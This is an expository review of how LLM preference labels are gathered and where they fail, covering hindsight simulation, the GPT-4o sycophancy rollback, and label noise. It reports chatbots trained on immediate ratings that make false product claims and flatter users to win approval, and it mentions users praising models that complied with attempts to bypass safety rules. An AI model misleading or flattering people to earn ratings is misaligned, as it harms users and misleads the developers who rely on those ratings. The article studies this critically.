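The definition of foresight value also covers outside annotators. A stranger who reads the log a month later, without learning how the laptop turned out, reads the same assurance about the battery and may also believe it. The stranger might look up the laptop's battery life in a test report, but they could have done that on the night of the conversation, so the month makes no difference. The annotators for InstructGPT and HelpSteer3-Preference had no hindsight either, because no user had acted on the responses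 they judged.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished behavior by imagining where it will lead, but the usual training method treats their choice as a measure of the reward already earned. If someone prefers a response because they expect it to lead to a good outcome, the reward model can learn that preference only as a quality of the text.

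### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice to see what happens can be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They tested it on three kinds of advice: what to buy in an online store, where to eat, and which online course to take. For shopping, it worked like this:

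1. Software generated three products, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. It left some features unspecified.
2. The chatbot could see the full list of features, but the customer could not. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.
3. The customer asked the chatbot questions, then bought one of the products or nothing.
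4. The customer compared two stores' chatbots and chose the more satisfactory one, either straight away or after learning whether the purchases met the requirement.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, supplied the outcomes and chose between the chatbots. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. They used the pairs to train chatbots based on two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

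They also scored each purchase independently of the customer's opinion, calling this score the *true utility*. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price at which the feature was available, divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

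The table shows the results for shopping with Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Labels | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Separate reward model | Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Separate reward model | Hindsight, simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
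| DPO | Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the one feature they needed. Yet these customers were almost perfectly satisfied when the conversation ended. Immediate labels also did more harm with a separate reward model than with DPO, a statistically significant difference.

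In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The chatbot trained on immediate labels recommended one for $1,010 and claimed it was 8K, although the list didn't specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on hindsight labels correctly recommended the one for $1,438.

Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course tasks. Training only on shopping apparently also affected how it handled other material. On a test of recognizing invented claims in answers to questions, its accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate labels, but was 58% after training on hindsight labels.

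Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a judge can miss by looking only a limited time ahead. Suppose each later step counts g times as much as the one before it, and the best and worst possible rewards at any step differ by R. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, the measured difference between two assistants is wrong by at most

g^(N+1) × R / (1 − g)

With g = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 when the judge sees no later steps, about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The limit shrinks only because the formula gives less weight to more distant consequences, so a judge who waits long enough will miss very little as measured by the formula. If a user slowly comes to depend on an assistant over several years, the formula may give this harm little weight even if it matters a lot to the user.

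### A test with 200 people

Language models had supplied all the training labels, so Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots on people. They recruited 200 participants through Prolific and gave each one shopping scenario and one of two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, chose questions from a short menu, and either bought something or left. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

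| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate labels | Chatbot trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference of 0.05 in the immediate ratings could easily be due to chance. After the outcome, the ratings were more than a point apart. A developer who collected only the immediate ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers.

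However, immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight labels, so people who were satisfied right away had often bought well. The researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. This suggests a problem with collecting on-policy data. If an assistant is learning to exaggerate, each new round of immediate labels may be less informative than the last.

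The study took about five minutes, and nobody spent their own money or lived with a television. Participants gave their "long-term" rating almost immediately after the first one. The results clearly show how people react when they learn that a chatbot misstated an important fact, but they are weaker evidence about advice whose effects take months to appear and depend on many other things.

In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and Llama-3.1-70B chose the same store as the majority all ten times. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in nine. A majority vote also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

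### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

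According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user ratings influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable responses, so the new reward probably increased sycophancy further.

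Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promises to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

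OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of user ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the thumbs ratings. Even so, the release decision resembles the study with 200 shoppers, where immediate ratings did not show that one chatbot was worse.

The expert testers had noticed a problem without knowing what would happen to users. OpenAI could have caught it by taking their doubts more seriously or by testing for sycophancy directly, without waiting for long-term outcomes. Anthropic later measured sycophancy directly and found that Claude gave sycophantic responses in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then looked for the situations that tended to produce these responses and wrote artificial training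 conversations about them. In relationship guidance, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

Researchers can also look for real users who rated advice before and after acting on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user in one of three ways:

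- **Beliefs**, as when Claude confirms someone's unfounded suspicion that their family is spying on them.
- **Value judgments**, as when someone lets Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Actions**, as when someone sends their partner a message that Claude wrote for them.

Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common.

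To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table compares each group with this baseline:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above the baseline for all three |
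| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above the baseline |
| Signs that the user's value judgments or actions had been distorted | Well below the baseline |

Users chose whether to rate a conversation, and probably did so more often when it had gone especially well or badly. No one rated a less risky response to the same message, so we can't tell whether these users liked the risky behavior itself or something else about the conversation.

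The timing of the ratings may also explain part of the difference. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. Risky conversations would therefore tend to score above the average for the whole period even if users rated them like any others from the same month. This could explain a difference of up to about four percentage points.

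The low ratings in the last row partly reflect how the classifier identified these cases. It often relied on users expressing regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had written for them, so it may have missed people who sent such a message and were happy with the result. The ratings therefore confirm that people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly, but they don't show how often following Claude's advice leads to regret.

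Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favored the same kind of behavior. They wrote 360 conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude write 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that the reward model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of risky ones by much, so a reward model doesn't necessarily favor everything that thumbs ratings do.

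In one of these invented conversations, a tired and hungry user with a report due that afternoon asked Claude to "just decide for me". One response told the user to stop work and eat. The other gave the same advice but left the decision to the user. The reward model preferred the first response, which the researchers had classified as risky, though it seems unlikely to do much harm. People sometimes want someone else to decide, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings may partly reflect this.

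### Good advice and bad luck

Hindsight can make a judge unfair to advice that was sensible when the user received it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor went ahead with the operation.

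The students gave the doctor's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. Across all the matched cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 points higher. This is *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when the outcome is no evidence of how good the decision was.

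In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again. Telling annotators to ignore luck may not prevent it. In the original experiments, the students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but their ratings still varied with the outcome.

But outcomes are sometimes good evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that they can reveal what a decision-maker knew, especially one with a reason to deceive the judge. When a customer discovers that an "8K" television isn't 8K, luck isn't the reason, because the chatbot had no basis for its claim. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the list of features determined whether each purchase met the requirement. Their results therefore show that hindsight can expose false claims, but not that it works as well when chance affects the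 outcome.

Some of the luck averages out with enough labels. If a sound recommendation usually works, most people who follow it will rate it well, and the occasional faulty battery will have little effect on the reward model. But simple choices between responses record how often advice turned out well without recording how much was at stake.

Suppose an assistant suggests an investment that gains $100 nine times out of ten and loses $2,000 the tenth time. On average, people who follow this advice lose $110. If everyone who gains prefers the advice to a response that advised against investing, and everyone who loses prefers the other response, the bad advice wins 90% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a reward gap of about 2.20 in its favor. Judges who overreact to bad luck would reduce the gap, but they would also penalize advice whose risks were worth taking.

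Simulation can avoid this problem. A developer could show the judge 20 possible results of the same advice, 18 with a gain of $100 and two with a loss of $2,000, and ask for a single judgment of them all. The judge would then see both the size of the loss and its probability, whereas a real user sees only one result.

### Wrong, missing and unnoticed outcomes

Simulated outcomes are useful only if they are realistic enough. In the shopping experiments, training still helped when the much smaller Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes. But checking a purchase against a list of features is easy to simulate, and no such list exists when someone asks whether to confront their sister.

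The argument that an assistant can't exploit a simulator's errors also has a gap. The assistant can't change what the simulator predicts will happen after a confrontation, but it can persuade the user to have one. If the simulator wrongly predicts that confrontations will end well, training will reward the assistant for recommending them. Honest wording wouldn't solve this problem, because the advice itself would be wrong.

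The protection is weaker still if the simulator reads the response. In the charity experiment, the simulated user decided whether to donate after reading the assistant's false promise to donate $2, so the promise could influence the outcome that the researchers used to judge it. Liang and colleagues' design calls for a simulator that works out what is true without reading the assistant's claims.

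Judgments based on real outcomes avoid these errors, but developers often don't learn what the outcomes were. Someone who follows Claude's advice and regrets it may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated how many people were harmed. The people who do return may be those with the most dramatic results, so developers can't assume their experiences are typical.

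Advice not to act is especially hard to judge. If an assistant talks someone out of applying for a job they would have got, nothing happens afterwards to show them that the advice was bad. In Liang and colleagues' study, people who bought nothing also received no new information before giving their second rating. Hindsight labels can therefore make an assistant too cautious, since they are more likely to reveal bad advice to act than bad advice not to act.

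Even people who act on advice may not learn what they missed. One simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight labels said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and found that its racks were adjustable, as the chatbot had said. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of *partial hindsight*, in which the judge learns only about the chosen product. They also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the judge receives full information, which they could provide because they had invented the products.

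Some people continue to approve of advice that misled them. In the Claude.ai ratings, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were rated above the baseline, and most of the users who had acted on such beliefs still held them. Some had lost money or ended relationships. Someone who ends a friendship because Claude agreed that the friend was spying on them may be glad the friendship is over. If asked again a month later, they could give another thumbs-up. Someone who can check whether the friend was really spying would be a better judge, and could often check before the friendship ends.

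## Label noise and the checks each design allows

Someone can know everything relevant to a choice and still record the wrong label because they clicked without reading. Researchers often use *label noise* for any label that differs from a reference they treat as correct, but these differences have three causes:

- **Careless error:** the person didn't read the responses properly or clicked the wrong button.
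- **Wavering:** the person read carefully, but the responses are so close that they might choose differently another day.
- **Disagreement:** different people read carefully and steadily prefer different responses.

Only carelessness is clearly a fault in the data. Wavering suggests that the responses are about equally good to that person, and disagreement may mean that no single label is right for everyone. The usual checks respond to different causes:

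| Check | What lowers the score | With paid annotators afterwards | With live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions with known answers | Carelessness | Mix them in with ordinary items | Users write their own questions |
| The same item twice | Carelessness and wavering | Show it again later | Users have no reason to answer twice |
| Several judges per item | Carelessness, wavering and disagreement | Send it to more people | Only one person wanted the answer |

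A developer can separate the causes of label noise by comparing how often annotators repeat their own choices with how often they match each other. If they repeat 95% of their own choices but match each other only 70% of the time, most of the mismatch comes from differing preferences. If they also repeat only 70% of their own choices, carelessness and wavering could explain all of it.

None of these checks suits live users. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that a platform can't control what its users ask or require them to judge a pair again. Outside annotators could judge the pair instead, but they may lack the user's context.

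### What inattention does to a label

Cai and Li describe a person's choices with a simple formula:

P(choose A) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of attentive people who would choose A. Attentiveness is the share of pairs that a person judges properly, and on the rest they choose at random. If p is 0.8 and attentiveness is 0.5, the person chooses A 65% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts an 80% share into a reward gap of 1.39 and a 65% share into a gap of 0.62. The reward model still ranks A first, but by less than half the correct margin. With a drift penalty of strength 1, training would multiply the odds of A over B by about 1.9 instead of 4.

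Inattention also makes it harder to tell which response is more popular. For A's share to be two standard errors above 50%, a developer needs about

4 × share × (1 − share) / (share − 1/2)²

labels. This is about 7 labels if A's share is 80% and about 40 if it is 65%, or 5.7 times as many.

Collecting several labels per item and keeping the majority's choice recovers some of the loss. If three people independently choose the better response 65% of the time, their majority is correct with probability

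0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.72

Five people would reach 76%. Using three people triples the cost of labeling each pair for a gain of seven percentage points, and the developer could spend the extra money on labels for other pairs instead. Voting also helps only when people make different mistakes, so it can't correct a bias toward longer responses that all three share.

### Checking paid annotators

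Developers often call test questions with known answers *golden questions*. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good golden question should have an answer nearly everyone accepts and should look like the rest of the work. If people are split evenly on a question, a "wrong" answer doesn't show whether the annotator was paying attention. Annotators who can spot the golden questions can read those carefully and rush through the others.

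A reward model was used to find suitable questions by selecting the pairs on which its predictions had the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets examined, its prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence.

They then asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were test questions. Half of the participants saw ordinary-looking test questions. The other half saw the same questions with an added line identifying each as an attention check and giving the response to select.

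| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if passed | Accuracy, if failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better, but with 45 people per group the difference could be due to chance. The announced checks were also confusing. One required participants to select a response explaining how to hurt a former partner on social media, although the task was to select the safer response, so a careful person could have failed it.

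Test questions measure attention on easy items. They don't show how a person judges close comparisons, and they can't reveal disagreement because the developer picks questions that people agree on.

A developer can instead ask an expert to label some of the same items. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many items this takes to tell a committed annotator from one who often guesses. On three of four datasets, it took 100 to 500 items per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. If each annotator labels 1,000 items a week, a company that can pay experts to check that many could have them do the labeling.

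Expert checks need so many items because careful people also disagree with experts. Suppose 80% of attentive people would choose A, and the expert also has an 80% chance of choosing it. A fully attentive annotator matches the expert 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and one with an attentiveness of 0.5 matches 59% of the time. Detecting this difference of nine percentage points takes many items.

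*How Humans Help LLMs* recommends repeated items instead, and models them as

P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (1 − w)/2

where w is how much the person wavers when paying attention, from 0 (never) to 1 (their two choices match only by chance). If w is 0.1, the fully attentive annotator repeats 95% of their choices and the half-attentive one repeats 72.5%. This difference is much easier to detect, and the company doesn't have to pay an expert.

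However, repeated items can't separate carelessness from wavering. Someone who repeats 80% of their choices could have an attentiveness of 0.6 and never waver, or be fully attentive with a w of 0.4. The 68% retest figure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is ambiguous in the same way. The formula also assumes that careless people choose at random, so the developer should swap the order of the responses the second time to detect anyone who always clicks on the left.

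### Finding careless users without testing them

Cai and Li propose a check for live users that needs no test questions or repeats:

1. For each message, the developer generates one response with a stronger model and one with a weaker model, and the user picks one.
2. The developer records how often each user picks the stronger model's response.
3. Engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate how often an attentive person would pick it.
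4. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among the users, and from this how attentive each user probably is.
5. The developer discards the labels of users who seem careless and trains on the rest.

The algorithm is *expectation-maximization* (EM), a standard way to estimate quantities that nobody can observe directly. It starts with a guess, for example that 80% of users are attentive (attentiveness 0.98) and 20% are casual (attentiveness 0.2). If a fully attentive person prefers the stronger model 74% of the time, the formula gives 73.5% for attentive users and 54.8% for casual users.

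An attentive user is about 4.2 times as likely as a casual one to pick the stronger model 34 times out of 50. If the starting guess is that 80% of users are attentive, a user with this record has a 94% probability of being attentive. The algorithm calculates this probability for every user, then uses the results to revise its estimates of how many users are attentive and how attentive each group is. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. It uses only the choices, not the text of the prompts or responses.

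Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users. When a user was attentive, a reward model made the choice, and otherwise the choice was random. They then trained a model with DPO, either on all the labels or on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting version for one set of prompts. In the last column, the researchers filtered users by their true attentiveness, which a real developer couldn't know.

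| Models that wrote the responses | How often the first is better | All labels | Filtered by the algorithm | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

In eight comparisons with different prompts, trained models and mixes of users, filtering out careless users raised the win rate by one to eight percentage points. Filtering doesn't help when one model writes both responses, because attentive and careless users then look the same.

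The same reward model made the attentive choices and decided which trained model won. The results therefore show that removing random choices helps when the rest come from a consistent judge, but they don't show how well the method works with real users. The method also requires the developer to show people a response from a weaker model.

A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with a true rate of 60%, or may have an attentiveness of 0.2 and a true rate of 100%, since 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.6. More choices from the same user wouldn't show which is the case. Step 3 is necessary because the developer needs outside information about the true rate.

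The main version of the method also assumes that the true rate is the same for everyone, so it can discard people with unusual tastes. If the rate is 80% for most people but 60% for a careful user who likes blunt answers, the algorithm would estimate this user's attentiveness at about 0.33. In the bread example, an expert who preferred the weaker model's short lists 80% of the time would seem completely inattentive, because the formula can't represent a careful person who usually prefers the weaker model.

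Cai and Li suggest estimating a separate rate for each group of users, such as doctoral students in the same subject. This would help if people's tastes follow known groups, but it wouldn't protect someone whose tastes are unusual within their group. They also note that attention may vary with the task. For example, a user may read two short answers carefully and skim two long ones. The method would then keep or discard all of that user's labels, even though it would be better to discard only those on the long answers.

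### How noisy public datasets are

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) gathered published noise rates and put the typical range at 20% to 40%. The rate for human labels on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, was 19% to 37%. Many of the other rates are for labels from reward models or AI judges. All the rates count differences from a reference label, so they can include disagreement as well as mistakes.

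Agreement between people gives another rough estimate. If every pair has a correct answer, and two people independently get it wrong with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Anthropic's 63% agreement implies that each person is wrong about one time in four, and OpenAI's 73% implies about one time in six. These estimates are too high if some people had different tastes.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people on Prolific judged pairs from Anthropic's dataset and matched the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time. They were judging short extracts from strangers' conversations, so the result doesn't mean that 44% of the original labels were wrong.

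Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in four datasets before training reward models on them. As they swapped more labels, the models' predictions moved toward 50%, and did so faster for Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena's votes than for UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels may have been noisier to begin with.

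This is plausible, but Anthropic's dataset also contained many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, and even careful people split almost evenly on those. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, so their apparent consistency isn't evidence of how well people label.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Flipping a random share f of the labels has the same effect as an attentiveness of 1 − 2f. If p is 0.8 and the developer flips 30% of the labels, A's share becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, the same as with an attentiveness of 0.4. Flipping experiments can therefore show how much carelessness is tolerable in training.

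Wu flipped labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the result. The last column shows how much accuracy a small reward model with 86 million parameters lost on labels that Wu had left unflipped:

| Labels flipped | Equivalent attentiveness | Reward gap the formula predicts if p = 0.8 | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.9 |
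| 20% | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.49 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 17.4 |

Accuracy falls slowly because it depends only on which response scores higher. As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, most labels still favor the better response. The reward gap shrinks much sooner. Wu found that flipping 16% of labels halved the average gap for the small model, while a model with two billion parameters reached that point at 33%. The formula predicts that the gap for a pair with p = 0.8 halves at 22%.

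Shen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy changed little until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large amount of noise.

The smaller gaps matter when developers use the reward model. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on unflipped labels then scored the selected responses. These responses improved less as the share of flipped labels rose, and with half of the labels flipped they were no better than randomly chosen ones. But the scores each reward model gave its own selections kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The model trained with half of the labels flipped, which makes them pure noise, also tended to give longer responses higher scores.

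Gao and colleagues measured how label noise affects a trained assistant. They treated a reward model's preferences as the correct labels, added errors, and trained a model with 770 million parameters using DPO. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a DPO-trained model from 63.6% to 55.2%, not far above chance.

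These results are fairly reassuring about occasional careless clicks, but real errors aren't random, because people make more of them on close pairs. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the reward models lost almost everything they had learned. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas someone who guesses on close pairs gets about half of them right, so ordinary carelessness should do less harm than Wu's flips did.

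Researchers still test new training methods mainly on randomly flipped labels. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. A method that does well in such tests may still fail if most annotators share a bias toward long answers, because their errors will all favor longer answers.

### Removing suspect labels

Developers can also look for bad labels after collection, whether the labels came from live users or paid annotators. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs whose two responses had similar scores. This helped when the errors were concentrated on close pairs, but not when they were spread at random, and dropping too many pairs made the assistant worse. Their filter used the same reward model that had defined the correct labels, so developers would probably see smaller gains in practice.

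Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most successful asked six public reward models to vote on each pair and removed the pair if more than half of them disagreed with its label. A variant flipped the label instead. The table shows the average score that another reward model gave the trained assistant's responses:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
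|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing labels worked better than flipping them on all four datasets, and flipping was worse than no cleaning on three. This makes sense because removing a good label by mistake loses one example, while flipping it adds a false label. GPT-4o as a single judge was less reliable than the vote, and removing the labels it disagreed with lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.51 to 5.66.

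But both the selection of labels to remove and the evaluation of the results relied on reward models, so the scores may partly reflect biases the models share. The vote, like Cai and Li's filter, can't distinguish a mistaken label from one that reflects unusual tastes. This problem may be worse for live data, because the reward models lack information the user had.

### When the recorded choice is not the one people made

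Annotators may not notice if the software records the wrong choice. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure, called *choice blindness*, by secretly switching people's choices and asking them to explain the result. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the switches.

Wu repeated the test with AI responses. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per participant, this page showed the response they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Their explanations fell into four groups:

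| What the explanation contained | Share of switches |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the switched response | 21% |
| Only general praise | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a response that explained why people associate Lucifer with Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

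The experiment suggests that developers can't rely on written reasons to catch recording errors, and that fluent reasons are weak evidence of a considered choice. It doesn't show that the original choices were random, since about a third of the explanations still fit the response the person had chosen, even though the person didn't object to the switch. The page showed only one response, so annotators who can see both might notice more switches.

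Wu describes a recording error in UltraFeedback, a scoring bug that affected which response counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. Live users might notice a switched choice more often, because they have to continue the conversation from the response they picked. Wu's participants never had to continue from a switched response, so the experiment doesn't test this.

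## Labels taken from users' own reactions

Users rarely compare two responses during a conversation, but they often react to the one they get. Someone who thanks the assistant or asks the same question again has given implicit feedback. A language model later reads the log and turns that feedback into a label.

### From a complaint to a training pair

Suppose the nursing student asks for a short summary of a chapter on wound care. The assistant writes 600 words, and she replies, "no, I asked for a shorter version". A developer could process this exchange as follows:

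1. A language model classifies her messages and marks this one as dissatisfaction with the previous response.
2. The model summarizes what she wanted, for example "a brief summary".
3. A model writes a new response to her original request, with this preference added to its instructions.
4. The developer stores the new response as "chosen" and the 600-word one as "rejected", then trains an assistant on many such pairs.

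The student rejected the long response, but she never saw the new one. The label combines her judgment of one response with a model's prediction about another. It would be the same even if the new summary left out the part she needed for her exam.

Her complaint was fair because she had asked for a short version, but users also complain about things they hadn't mentioned. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. An assistant trained on that exchange might give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. When the researchers had a model sort complaints from real conversations, it classified only 48% as applying to everyone asking the same question.

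The classifier can also miss complaints or flag them where there are none. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every follow-up message in about 100 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise is rarer than complaint and can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model when it went along with improper requests. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. A developer who rewarded all praised responses would be rewarding the model for complying with some of these requests.

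### An early comparison with outside annotators

Researchers used users' reactions as labels before ChatGPT existed. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) studied people who chatted by voice with an Alexa chatbot and could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. Outside annotators later read transcripts of some of these conversations, marked each response as appropriate or not, and rated each conversation overall. Software scored how positive or negative the user sounded in each reply, using both the words and the audio.

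The table shows how well the average of each turn-level measure correlated with the overall ratings:

| Turn-level measure | Correlation with the user's rating | Correlation with the annotator's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment of the user's replies | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The annotators' labels predicted users' satisfaction very poorly. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that annotators missed the tone of voice, and that users may have forgotten earlier parts of a spoken conversation that annotators could reread. Cheerful people may also both sound positive and give high ratings, whatever the chatbot says. That would raise the correlation between sentiment and ratings without making sentiment a better measure of how good the responses were.

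The researchers also trained models to predict the quality of a response, one on annotators' labels for 500 conversations and another on users' reactions in 6,215 conversations that nobody had annotated turn by turn. The reactions were the user's sentiment and whether the user ended the chat. In new conversations with ordinary users, the predictions of the model trained on annotations had a correlation of 0.29 with annotators' labels, compared with 0.22 for the model trained on reactions. In conversations with paid testers, the model trained on reactions did better (0.35 against 0.23). These results suggest that reactions could replace annotation fairly well, but the test measured agreement with annotators, whose labels barely matched what users thought.

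Text is harder to interpret than speech. When Ghazarian and colleagues used only the words, their software treated "no" as negative even when the user was just answering the chatbot's question.

### Three systems built from ChatGPT logs

WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. Three systems have used it to train newer models:

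| System | What it extracts | Who judged the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback (2024) | 20,281 preference pairs | GPT-4 models |
| Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (2025) | Rewritten responses and descriptions of users | OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and ten people |
| WildReward (2026) | 186,000 responses, each with a satisfaction level | AI judges and automatic checks |

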